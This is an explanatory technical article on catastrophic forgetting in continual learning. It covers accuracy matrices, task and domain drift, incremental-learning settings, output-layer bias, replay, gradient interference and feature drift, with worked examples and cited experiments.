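# Catastrophic forgetting under task drift, and what average accuracy over learned tasks measures

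## Training one classifier on a sequence of tasks

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of accuracy on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. A network that has learned to recognise mugs and staplers, and then trains for a while only on bicycles and lamps, will often fail on mugs and staplers afterwards. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning, the field that studies this problem, as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. Researchers usually summarise a result with the average accuracy over all tasks learned so far. How well that average measures forgetting depends on how they set up the tasks and what they compare it with.

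Training a large network takes a lot of computation. Adding new knowledge by training the finished network on only the new data would avoid repeating that work, but it makes the network forget what it learned earlier. Van de Ven and colleagues add that even continuing to train on old and new data together often gives poor results, and that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on all the data at regular intervals, despite the computation required.

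### The classifier and ordinary training

An image classifier takes in an image, scores each possible class, and answers with the class that has the highest score. Nearly all of the network is the backbone, which turns the image into features, a list of numbers that describe what is in the picture. The last layer, called the output layer, turns those features into class scores, usually by taking a different weighted sum of them for each class. Forgetting can happen in the backbone, which all classes share, or in the output layer, where each class has its own weights.

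Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the scores are on a labelled image, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the error grows fastest. Each update takes a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell_i(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch to estimate the average gradient over the whole training set, because computing that average exactly would be far too slow. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of training ResNet-50, a common image network, on the 1.28 million images in ImageNet. Training with batches of 256 images takes 450,000 updates, and the same number of updates on the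 full dataset would need 5,000 times as much computation.

When a batch is drawn at random, with every training image equally likely to be in it, its gradient equals the gradient over the whole training set on average, and the errors of individual steps tend to cancel. Training software therefore reshuffles the data before every pass. A batch that happened to contain only mugs would push the network towards answering "mug" more often, but in shuffled data the staplers and lamps in the next few batches push it back.

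Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, formally state the assumption behind standard training that examples are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. A sequence of tasks violates this assumption. Batches are still random within the current task, so each step is a fair estimate of how to improve on that task, but the update doesn't take earlier tasks into account.

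The same paper compares shuffled and sequential training on handwritten digits, using a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The digits were in 20 groups of 1,000 images, and each group was rotated by a different fixed angle. The network reached an average test accuracy of 83% after one pass through shuffled data from all the groups, and 89% after five. When it was trained on the groups in sequence, accuracy was 53% with one pass per group and fell to 43% with five.

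Forgetting explains only part of that gap. With one pass, accuracy on the earlier groups fell by an average of 8 percentage points after the network learned them, so most of the 30-point shortfall comes from groups it never learned well. With five passes, the drop was 40 points, which accounts for most of the gap.

### The sequence and its accuracy table

The network trains on the data for task 1, then on the data for task 2, and so on through the last task. It starts each new task with the weights from the previous one and no longer has access to earlier training data, except that some methods keep a small memory of old examples. Each task also has a test set that is never used for training, and the experimenter keeps all the test sets throughout.

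The sharp boundaries between tasks are a simplification. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that real data can shift gradually, that old tasks can return, and that some methods depend on knowing when a task ends. Still, the protocol lets researchers identify exactly when the network learned something and when it lost it.

To keep track, the experimenter tests the network on every task after each stage of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed collecting the results in a matrix. Write a(t,j) for the accuracy on task j measured after training on task t. With three tasks the table looks like this:

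| | Test set of task 1 | Test set of task 2 | Test set of task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | a(1,1) | | |
| After training on task 2 | a(2,1) | a(2,2) | |
| After training on task 3 | a(3,1) | a(3,2) | a(3,3) |

Each row gives the accuracy of one set of weights on all the tasks learned so far. Each column tracks accuracy on a single task, starting on the diagonal, just after the network learned it. The entries below the diagonal show how later training changed that accuracy. If the first column reads 95%, 70%, 40%, the network learned task 1 well and then lost most of it. If it reads 40%, 40%, 40%, the network never learned task 1 properly and forgot nothing. Both columns end at 40%, so they contribute equally to the final average accuracy, which is the mean of the bottom row.

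The blank cells belong to tasks that the network has not trained on yet. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato fill these in too, to see whether earlier tasks help with later ones, but forgetting shows up only on and below the diagonal. They also note that one can test more often than once per task, even after every training example. Each column then becomes a learning curve, which can show accuracy dropping and recovering between two rows of the small table.

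### McCloskey and Cohen's addition facts

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the first demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. Researchers had already expected new training to disturb old knowledge somewhat but, according to van de Ven and colleagues, they thought the effect would be mild. Hinton and co-workers had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

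McCloskey and Cohen used a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, which received two digits and an operation and had to produce the answer. French (1999), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, gives the design and the result. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts, and along the way the experimenters retested the ones. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five trials later they stood at 1%, and by trial 15 there were none. (As French lists them, both sets contain 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, so the zero presumably leaves those two out.)

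In the table's notation, a(1,1) was 100% and a(2,1) was 0%. Unlike in the image experiments, the test items were the training items, so the result measures recall of memorised answers rather than accuracy on unseen examples.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that McCloskey and Cohen's network learned the whole set of single-digit sums when the problems came in random order. The network was therefore large enough for the task, and the order of training made the difference. The result was "catastrophic" in comparison with human forgetting. In the human experiments that French describes, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and they lost the old pairs fairly gradually.

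Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the simulation the same year, with 16 problems in each set and no overlap between the sets. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones problems the network answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five passes. They confirmed the effect but disputed its importance, since children do not learn arithmetic in strict blocks and a little retraining on the ones quickly restored the answers. This is a reasonable objection to the experiment as a model of human memory, but it is less relevant to an engineer who no longer has the old training data to retrain on.

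Ashley (2020), in *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, also found severe forgetting in a simple modern network that learned to classify handwritten digits a few classes at a time.

### Keeping old abilities and learning new ones

Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning anything new. French calls this the stability–plasticity problem, which is how to design a system that is sensitive to new input but not radically disrupted by it. Stability means keeping old abilities and plasticity means acquiring new ones. French attributes forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, but this sharing also lets the network generalise, so removing it can weaken generalisation.

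In the accuracy table, the diagonal shows plasticity, which is how well the network does on each task just after training on it. The entries below the diagonal show stability, which is how well the network retains that accuracy as it trains on later tasks. Naive fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting, tends to give high accuracy on the diagonal and much lower accuracy further down each column. A frozen network keeps its initial accuracy on every task, so each column is constant.

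Methods that protect old tasks fall between these two, and van de Ven and colleagues note that less forgetting often comes with a weaker ability to learn new things. Training on all the data seen so far would avoid this trade-off, but the storage and computation required grow with every task.

The results on rotated digits show that a method can avoid forgetting and still have low average accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also tried a separate network for each of the 20 tasks, each with a twentieth of the single network's hidden units. Training on a new task leaves the old networks unchanged, and the measured forgetting was zero. Yet average accuracy after one pass was 56%, only slightly better than the 53% of the single network, which did forget. Their own method, which keeps some old examples and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them, reached 86%.

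### Labelled source images and unlabelled target images

The experiments on the Office-31 and Office-Home image collections add a second difficulty. In *Continuous Domain Adaptation with Variational Domain-Agnostic Feature Replay* (Lao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the model learns from labelled images of one kind, such as product photographs, and has to classify images of another kind, such as clip art, for which it gets no labels. Each kind of image is called a domain. The labelled images are the source and the unlabelled images are the target, though Lao and colleagues call them support and query. Training on both so that the classifier works on the target is called unsupervised domain adaptation, because the target labels are missing, even though the source labels are available. The usual approach, which Lao and colleagues follow, trains the model to predict the source labels correctly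 and to make the features of source and target images as alike as possible, so that an output layer that fits the source also fits the target. Experimenters use the true target labels only for scoring. In a task sequence, each task has source and target images of the same classes, and both sets become unavailable when the next task begins. The entry a(t,j) is then accuracy on the target images of task j. It can be low on the diagonal, before any forgetting, because a classifier trained on labelled photographs may recognise clip art poorly.

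### Why classifiers start from a pretrained backbone

Almost everyone now starts a task sequence from a pretrained network instead of random weights. Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset, often ImageNet, before training it on the tasks of interest. The backbone already produces useful features before the first task, so each task needs less data and training.

Pretraining also reduces forgetting. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2021) compares pretrained and random starting weights on sequences of image and text tasks. In one experiment, a small language model was trained on five topic-classification tasks in a row. The pretrained and randomly initialized versions began with about the same accuracy, but the pretrained one lost much less of its accuracy on the first task as it trained on later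 ones. The same pattern appeared in all the settings tested.

Mehta and colleagues write that fine-tuning all the weights of a pretrained backbone is typically the most accurate option, but that it leaves the network open to severe forgetting. The network also gradually loses what it learned in pretraining. *Transfer without Forgetting* (2022) tracked how far a fine-tuned backbone moves from its starting point and concluded that only the first task gets the full benefit of pretraining, since every later task starts from weights that have already drifted.

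The alternative is to freeze the backbone and train only small added parts. *Dual-Imbalance Continual Learning for Real-World Food Recognition* (2026) calls this a dominant approach among methods that use pretrained models. *SAILS* (2026) cites earlier work in which a frozen backbone with a simple nearest-mean classifier beat more complex methods. Such a classifier stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average, so adding a class doesn't change the averages of the old ones.

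A classifier can get worse on old classes even when its pretrained weights are frozen. Mehta and colleagues say that a model with frozen pretrained weights undergoes no catastrophic forgetting, which is right for the features but not always for the whole classifier. Some methods learn a set of small add-ons called prompts and pick the ones that seem to suit each image. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that these methods can pick the wrong prompts when the model isn't given the task an image belongs to, and that predictions for old classes then get worse.

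Pretraining also makes the accuracy table harder to interpret. *CI-CBM* (2026) raises the question of whether anything in these experiments is truly new to a model pretrained on a dataset as large as ImageNet. For example, ImageNet has a class for coffee mugs, and Office-31 has one for mugs. A high score on a task that includes mugs may come mostly from pretraining and little from what the network learned or retained during the sequence.

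## What changes between tasks: new classes, new labels or new images

A new task can introduce new classes of objects, a new rule for labelling familiar images, or familiar objects in a different visual style. All three can lower accuracy on earlier tasks, but only a new labelling rule makes the new training data contradict the old.

Let X stand for an image and Y for its label. The data for a task follow a joint distribution, which is the product of two parts:

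$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

Here P(X) is how often each image turns up, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is for a given image. Lao and colleagues define task drift as a change in P(Y|X), and domain drift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Their example of domain drift is a medical model that receives data from one hospital after another. The equipment and patients differ between hospitals, but the relation between the data and the right answer should stay the same.

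The older term concept drift covers both. Lao and colleagues trace it to work from 1986 and use it for any change in the joint distribution. Other authors divide concept drift into real and virtual drift, though they have disagreed about how to distinguish the two. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call drift real if the correct labels of some past inputs change, and virtual if they all stay the same. Virtual drift need not involve anything new. *Federated Continual Learning* (2025) gives the example of a shopping website where the share of visitors from search engines falls from 50% to 30%, while the share from social media rises from 30% to 50%. The relation between traffic and sales stays the same, but a model fitted to the old mix may predict poorly.

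On paper, then, task drift corresponds to real drift and domain drift to virtual drift. New classes complicate this.

### Three pairs of tasks

Consider a classifier that first learns to tell photographs of mugs from photographs of pens. Its second task could differ in any of these ways:

| Second task | Images, P(X) | Class frequencies, P(Y) | Correct label for a given image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of desks and lamps | Change | Change | Stays the same |
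| The same photographs under a new labelling rule | Stay the same | May change | Changes |
| Clip art of mugs and pens | Change | Stay the same | Stays the same |

When the second task introduces desks and lamps, all four classes belong to one label list. The label "mug" keeps its meaning during the second task, but the training data no longer contain any mugs. A function that names the object in the picture is correct on both tasks.

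Deciding whether P(Y|X) has changed is harder. P(Y|X) is P(X,Y) divided by P(X), and for a photograph of a mug both are zero in the second task, so P(Y|X) is undefined there and can't be compared with its old value. P(X) and P(Y) have clearly changed, however, and Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, call this virtual concept drift. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (2022) and Cossu and colleagues also count new classes as virtual drift, which makes Lao and colleagues' usage somewhat unusual.

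Cluttered pictures are an exception, because their P(Y|X) can change between tasks. For example, a photograph of a mug on a desk might be labeled "mug" in the first task and "desk" in the second.

For the new labelling rule, suppose that the two labels are "keep" and "discard". The first task is to keep mugs and discard pens, and the second is to keep pens and discard mugs. A function of the image alone gives one answer per photograph, and that answer is right in exactly one of the two tasks. If both tasks use the same test photographs, the two accuracies add up to 100% and their average is always 50%, whatever the network or the training method. If the new rule changes the labels of only a fraction $r$ of the photographs, the highest possible average is

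$$1-\frac{r}{2}$$

which is 90% when a fifth of the labels change. A function that receives the task number along with the image has no such ceiling, because it can answer "keep" for a mug in task 1 and "discard" for the same mug in task 2.

Lesort and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which medical researchers revise the names of diseases, so the same symptoms call for a different diagnosis. Here the user may want lower accuracy on the old task. In the mugs and pens example, a network that has learned the second rule perfectly has a(2,1) = 0, which is not a failure if the user wanted the new rule. Cossu and colleagues write that continual learning research rarely studies this kind of drift. They also warn that replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into later training, can prevent training from converging when the old and new examples have conflicting labels.

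Clip art creates no such conflict, since one function can assign the label "mug" to both the photograph and the drawing. Clip art never occurs in the first task, so here too it is an assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed, meaning that one labelling rule covers both kinds of image. The same assumption is just as reasonable for mugs and desks, so P(X) and P(Y|X) alone don't distinguish new classes from new image styles. Lesort and colleagues separate them by P(Y), which changes when the classes are new and stays the same in their definition of domain drift.

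When the second task brings new classes or a new kind of image, such as clip art, one function fits both tasks, and a large enough network could in principle represent it. If the network still forgets, the cause is training on the tasks one after the other, as it was with McCloskey and Cohen's addition facts.

### How a class split simulates task drift

Lao and colleagues divide Office-31 and Office-Home into groups of classes "to simulate the task drift in a non-stationary environment". Taken literally, their definition of task drift does not cover this, because dividing a dataset by class does not change any image's correct label.

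The description is right if P(Y|X) means the distribution of labels that a network can learn from the current task's data alone. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class. While the network trains on desks and lamps, "mug" is never the correct class, so any probability assigned to it raises the loss. The data contain no photographs of mugs, so the loss does not increase if the network learns to assign "mug" zero probability on those too. For the network being trained, the rule has effectively changed from "answer mug or pen" to "answer desk or lamp".

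A class split therefore affects the network in much the same way as a real change of rule, although each image still has a single correct answer, so "simulate" is a fair word for it. Lao and colleagues also attribute task drift to a change in the definition of the task, and choosing between desks and lamps is a different task from choosing between mugs and pens.

Their method relies on the tasks being compatible. They train one classifier on features from the current task and generated features from earlier tasks, which keep their old labels. If the new task reversed those labels, this would train the classifier to give opposite answers for the same objects, unless the features happened to indicate the task. Their results are therefore evidence about learning new classes, but provide little evidence about changes in the labelling rule.

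### Whether the task is known at test time

The difficulty of a sequence depends on how the data drift, what the network receives with each test image and which answers it can choose from. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, use the last two factors to distinguish three settings. They write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of images, $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of tasks and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of labels within a task.

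| Setting | Is the task known at test time? | Does the list of possible answers grow? | Function to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | No, only the classes of the image's own task count | $\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{Y}$ |
| Domain-incremental | No | No, all tasks share the same labels | $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$ |
| Class-incremental | No | Yes, with each task | $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}\times\mathcal{Y}$ |

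Moving from photographs to clip art fits naturally in the domain-incremental setting, and moving from mugs and pens to desks and lamps fits naturally in the class-incremental setting. The contradictory labels can be learned only in the task-incremental setting, because both tasks use the same photographs and a model can't tell from them which rule applies.

The same network can classify an image correctly in one setting and incorrectly in another. Suppose that, after training on both pairs of objects, it gives a photograph of a mug these scores: mug 2.0, pen 0.5, desk 1.0, lamp 3.1. To turn scores into probabilities, a classifier raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for the classes it may choose from.

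In the task-incremental setting, the network also receives the image's task label, task 1, so only "mug" and "pen" compete. "Mug" gets a probability of 82%, and the answer is right. In the class-incremental setting, all four classes compete. "Lamp" gets 65% and "mug" only 22%, so the answer is wrong, although the weights and scores are the same.

The lower probability comes from the extra work of identifying the task:

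$$P(\text{mug}\mid x) = P(\text{task 1}\mid x)\;P(\text{mug}\mid x,\text{task 1}) \approx 0.27 \times 0.82 \approx 0.22$$

The network separates mugs from pens well, but it assigns only 27% of the probability to the two classes of task 1. Van de Ven and colleagues report in their 2024 chapter that inferring the task is often the particularly difficult part of class-incremental learning.

In a domain-incremental version, both tasks need the same labels. For example, the question could be whether the object is for writing, with "yes" for pens and desks and "no" for mugs and lamps. An experimenter would normally train a network with two outputs for this, but translating the four-way network's answers illustrates the difference. Its answer of "lamp" for a mug becomes "no", which is correct.

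Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran this comparison on Split MNIST, a standard test that divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In the domain-incremental version, the network only has to classify a digit as the first or second of its pair, which means even or odd if the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After naive fine-tuning, the final average accuracy was 84% in the task-incremental setting, 60% in the domain-incremental setting and 20% in the class-incremental setting, compared with 50%, 50% and 10% for random guessing. The 20% is what a network gets if it is always right on the last pair and always wrong on the other four. Training on all the digits at once gave at least 98% in every setting.

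Whether a method appears to work can also depend on the setting. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, scored 99% in the task-incremental setting and 21% in the class-incremental one. Even in the task-incremental setting, it did not beat using a separate small network for each task, which cannot forget and reached 99.6%. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that researchers often set too low a standard when the task is known, and that a method should have to beat those separate networks.

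An earlier preprint, *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), lists the settings in order of increasing difficulty, but that order does not always hold. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the 2022 paper reports that training on all classes at once gave 47% accuracy in the domain-incremental version and 50% in the class-incremental version. The domain-incremental version had only ten labels, but each covered ten classes grouped at random, which probably made that version hard to learn.

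### How papers use the terms now

Recent papers keep the three names but do not always define them the same way. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes task- from class-incremental learning by whether the model receives the task's identity at test time. If a model learns animals and then vehicles, a class-incremental test offers it all the classes without indicating which group the image comes from. *Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models* (2026) instead uses the labels to distinguish class-incremental tasks, which bring new classes, from domain-incremental tasks, which bring data from another domain with the same set of labels.

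These definitions usually agree, provided "labels" means the network's required outputs. The digits 0 and 2 belong to different classes if the network has to identify the digit, but to the same class if it only has to classify digits as even or odd. Cossu and colleagues use the even-or-odd task as an example of domain-incremental learning, even though every task introduces new digits.

Lao and colleagues number all the classes in one list and train one classifier across the tasks, so their class splits most closely match class-incremental learning. But their encoder, which produces the features, also takes a code for the current task as input. Supplying the right code with a test image would reveal which task the image came from, making the test easier than a class-incremental one.

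New classes and new kinds of image can also arrive together. In *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) give the example of chest X-ray models during the COVID-19 pandemic, which needed a new diagnostic class while scanners and patient populations varied between hospitals. They add that it is typically unknown which step in the sequence a test image belongs to.

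A method that handles new images well may not handle new classes well. In *Class-Incremental Domain Adaptation*, Kundu, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) adapted a model from Amazon product pictures to DSLR photographs, two of the domains in Office-31. Some classes appeared only in the DSLR photographs, and the adaptation method put all of these into one "unknown" group. The researchers then labelled 5% of the images in that group and trained a classifier on them. Accuracy was 95.9% on the shared classes and 17.7% on the new ones. The researchers conclude that the adaptation had blurred the differences between the new classes. Having so few labels presumably hurt as well.

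### Where one task ends and the next begins

All three settings start with data already divided into tasks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, object that a stream of data has no built-in tasks. An experimenter decides where to divide it, and that choice affects how much forgetting they measure.

In one experiment, a small "student" network learned to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. The change was smooth, so the path had no natural task boundaries. The path was then cut into fewer or more tasks, with the total amount of training held constant. With more tasks, the student finished with higher error on the parts of the path least like the final task and lower error on the parts that resembled it, even when those came much earlier. Running the tasks in reverse order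 reversed the pattern.

This was a toy problem with no classes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to image classifiers. But the number of classes per task can greatly affect them too. Korte and colleagues cite a 2024 study of continual-learning methods that add prompts to a frozen network, in which performance collapsed as the number of classes per task fell to one.

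## How later training lowers accuracy on earlier tasks

Training on a new task lowers accuracy on old tasks in two main ways. It lowers the output layer's scores for old classes relative to those for new ones, and it changes the backbone's features for old images so that they no longer match the output layer.

### Old classes lose score in the output layer

Let $z_k$ be the score of class $k$ and $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ its probability. On an image whose true class is $y$, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

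$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. The term $-z_y$ adds $-1$ if $k$ is the true class and nothing otherwise, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent raises the score of the true class and lowers every other score in proportion to that class's probability. If the current task contains only classes C and D, the old classes A and B are never the true class, so every step lowers their scores, though by less as their probabilities approach zero.

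These steps act on new images, and they affect old images through the weights. The output layer computes $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the image's feature vector, $w_k$ holds the weights of class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. One step of size $\eta$ on a new image with features $h'$ changes A's score on an old image with features $h$ by

$$\Delta z_A = -\eta \, p_A(h') \, (h \cdot h' + 1)$$

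The 1 comes from the bias, which affects all images equally. The rest of the change grows with the overlap between the two images' features.

Suppose an image of class A starts with a score of 3 for A and 0 for the other classes. Training on C and D then lowers A and B by 2 and raises C and D by 2:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
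| Score after | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability after | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The network's answer is now wrong, although the image's features have not changed. Changes to the four biases alone could have caused the error. A still scores 3 points higher than B, so the network would answer correctly in a task-incremental test, where A and B are the only options.

Adjusting the new-class scores can repair this kind of damage. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) multiplies all of these scores by one number and adds another, after fitting both numbers on a small validation set with the rest of the network frozen. In the example, subtracting 4 from the scores of C and D restores A's probability to 0.87.

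Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the output layer in isolation by training it on features from a frozen pretrained backbone. As an illustration, they split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. After the last task, the two most recent classes had clearly larger biases and longer weight vectors than the others. Both differences make the layer more likely to predict those classes, whatever the image shows.

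### Stored images reduce the bias but may not remove it

The gradient on a class's score, averaged over the training data, is the mean probability the network gives the class, minus the class's share of the training images. That share is zero for a class absent from the training data. Replay makes the share positive, but often very small.

In *SS-IL*, Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet into ten tasks of 100 classes and kept a memory of 10,000 old images. By the tenth task, the memory held about 11 images for each of the 900 old classes, while each new class had roughly 1,300. The old classes made up 90% of all classes but supplied only about 7% of the training images. After training, the network assigned most test images from earlier tasks to classes from the tenth.

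The network also trained to reproduce the outputs of its previous version, a common protection against forgetting called distillation. Ahn and colleagues argue that distillation can preserve the bias. When they gave the previous version images from the new task, it mostly predicted classes from the last task it had learned, and the new version was then trained to reproduce those predictions.

*Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes a remedy for this bias, which is to compute the loss only over the classes present in the current batch. Absent classes then drop out of the sum, so the gradient on their scores is zero. Lesort and colleagues tested a similar approach that blocks updates to the output weights of absent classes.

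Neither remedy trains the network to tell A from C. A new class's weights, trained without old images, can still give a high score to an old image that resembles the new class. The backbone may also lack the features needed to separate the old classes from the new ones. If the first task is to tell a red square from a blue square and the second is to tell a red circle from a blue circle, colour is enough for each task, but telling all four apart also requires shape.

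Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, measured the effect of missing features that separate classes from different tasks. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and trained one backbone with all classes competing and another with classes competing only within their own task. They used replay for both and rebalanced the output layers afterwards. With the largest replay memory, final accuracy was 66.8% for the first backbone and 56.6% for the second. Errors between classes that a network never learned to separate lower average accuracy in the same way as errors caused by forgetting.

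### When the gradients of two tasks oppose each other

The backbone's weights affect the scores of every class, so a change that helps one task can hurt another. Let $g_{old}$ and $g_{new}$ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to these shared weights. A small step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the old loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{old} \approx -\eta \; g_{old} \cdot g_{new}$$

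When two tasks share weights, training on the new task can also change the loss on the old one. A small training step lowers the old loss if the two tasks' gradients point in broadly the same direction, making their dot product positive, and raises it if they point in opposing directions, making the dot product negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls the first effect transfer and the second interference.

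A model with two weights shows how interference develops. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its loss is half the squared error. The old task has one example, with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The new task also has one example, with inputs (1, 0) and target 0. After learning the old task, the model has weights (1, 1), which fit it exactly. It then trains on the new task with a step size of 0.5:

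| Stage | Weights | Old loss | New loss | Old gradient | New gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| After one step | (0.5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.125 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | −0.25 |
| After two steps | (0.25, 1) | 0.281 | 0.031 | (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, 0) | −0.19 |
| In the limit | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

When training on a new task begins, the gradient of the old task's loss is zero because that loss is at its minimum. The first-order formula therefore predicts no forgetting on the first step. The old task's loss still rises because the formula is exact only for infinitely small steps. Once the weights have moved, the old task's gradient opposes the new task's gradient for the rest of training.

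The weights (0, 2) would fit both examples. Training on the new task alone doesn't reach them, because the new example has $x_2 = 0$ and so training on it leaves $w_2$ unchanged. If each update left out any change that would affect the old output, it would lower $w_1$ and raise $w_2$ by equal amounts, and the model would move from (1, 1) to (0, 2) without forgetting the old example. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes this kind of projection for full networks.

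Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives an exact formula for forgetting when the backbone is frozen, the loss is half the squared error and the network has learned the old task perfectly. The rise in the old loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top \Sigma \, \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the output weights and $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over the old images. This equals half the average squared change in the network's output on those images. In the two-weight model, the output on the old example falls from 2 to 1, which gives the loss of 0.5 in the table.

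An update therefore causes no forgetting if it leaves the outputs on all old images unchanged. Such an update is always possible when the two tasks use separate feature directions. When the tasks share features but need different outputs for them, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, as when the labels "keep" and "discard" swap between tasks.

### Old features drift

When the shared weights move, the feature vectors of old images move too. This is feature drift. The falling scores of old classes contribute to it, because the gradient passes back through the output layer. For shared weights $\theta$, the chain rule gives

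$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\right) \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Each term for an old class changes the backbone so that the class's score on the new image falls. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) argues that these changes alter the combinations of weights to which the old task is sensitive. The argument assumes that an old class's score depends on the same weights for new images as for old ones, which is most plausible when the old and new images look alike.

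In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe how drift affects individual features, treating a feature such as "yellow" as a vector in a layer's activations. Later training can shorten the vector, so that the signal fades, or turn it towards other features, so that they overlap. It can also turn the vector away from the direction that the next layer reads. Retraining the next layer can fix this misreading, but no later layer can recover information destroyed by fading or overlap.

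In one simplified mathematical model, forgetting is mildest when the two tasks activate different features, because inactive features receive no gradient. It is worst when the tasks activate the same features but use them in conflicting ways. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can weaken even inactive features.

The researchers also trained a vision transformer, an image network, on five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks with a separate output layer for each. Fading seemed to be the main cause of forgetting. Rebuilding the output layers to match the new feature directions restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly on the others. They call these results preliminary, partly because their method only approximates the network's features.

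Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 without replay and compared old classes with classes it had never seen. They measured the strength of each class's average features along the directions that separate the current classes. For old classes, this strength fell almost to zero soon after a new task began, making them indistinguishable from the unseen classes by this measure.

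The signal that still distinguishes the old classes lies in directions that the current task does not use. According to the paper's theory, only weight decay erodes this signal once training has settled. At the learning rate and weight decay the paper lists for CIFAR-100, the signal would shrink by about 15% over 200 passes through a task's data. The sharp initial drop must have another cause, and the theory does not cover this early stage of training.

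### Which layers change, and which tasks interfere

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found evidence that drift in the layers nearest the output is the main source of forgetting in the backbone. They trained three convolutional networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Each task had its own output layer, so the bias towards recent classes could not explain any loss of accuracy. Accuracy on the first five classes still fell from 87% to 48% in DenseNet, from 77% to 59% in ResNet and from 80% to 59% in VGG.

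The researchers used three methods to find where in the network the forgetting occurred. They compared each layer's activations before and after the second task, and found that the layers near the input stayed similar while those near the output changed a lot. They froze the lowest layers during the second task, and this barely affected how well the network learned that task. Finally, they reset some layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers restored much more of the lost accuracy than resetting the lowest.

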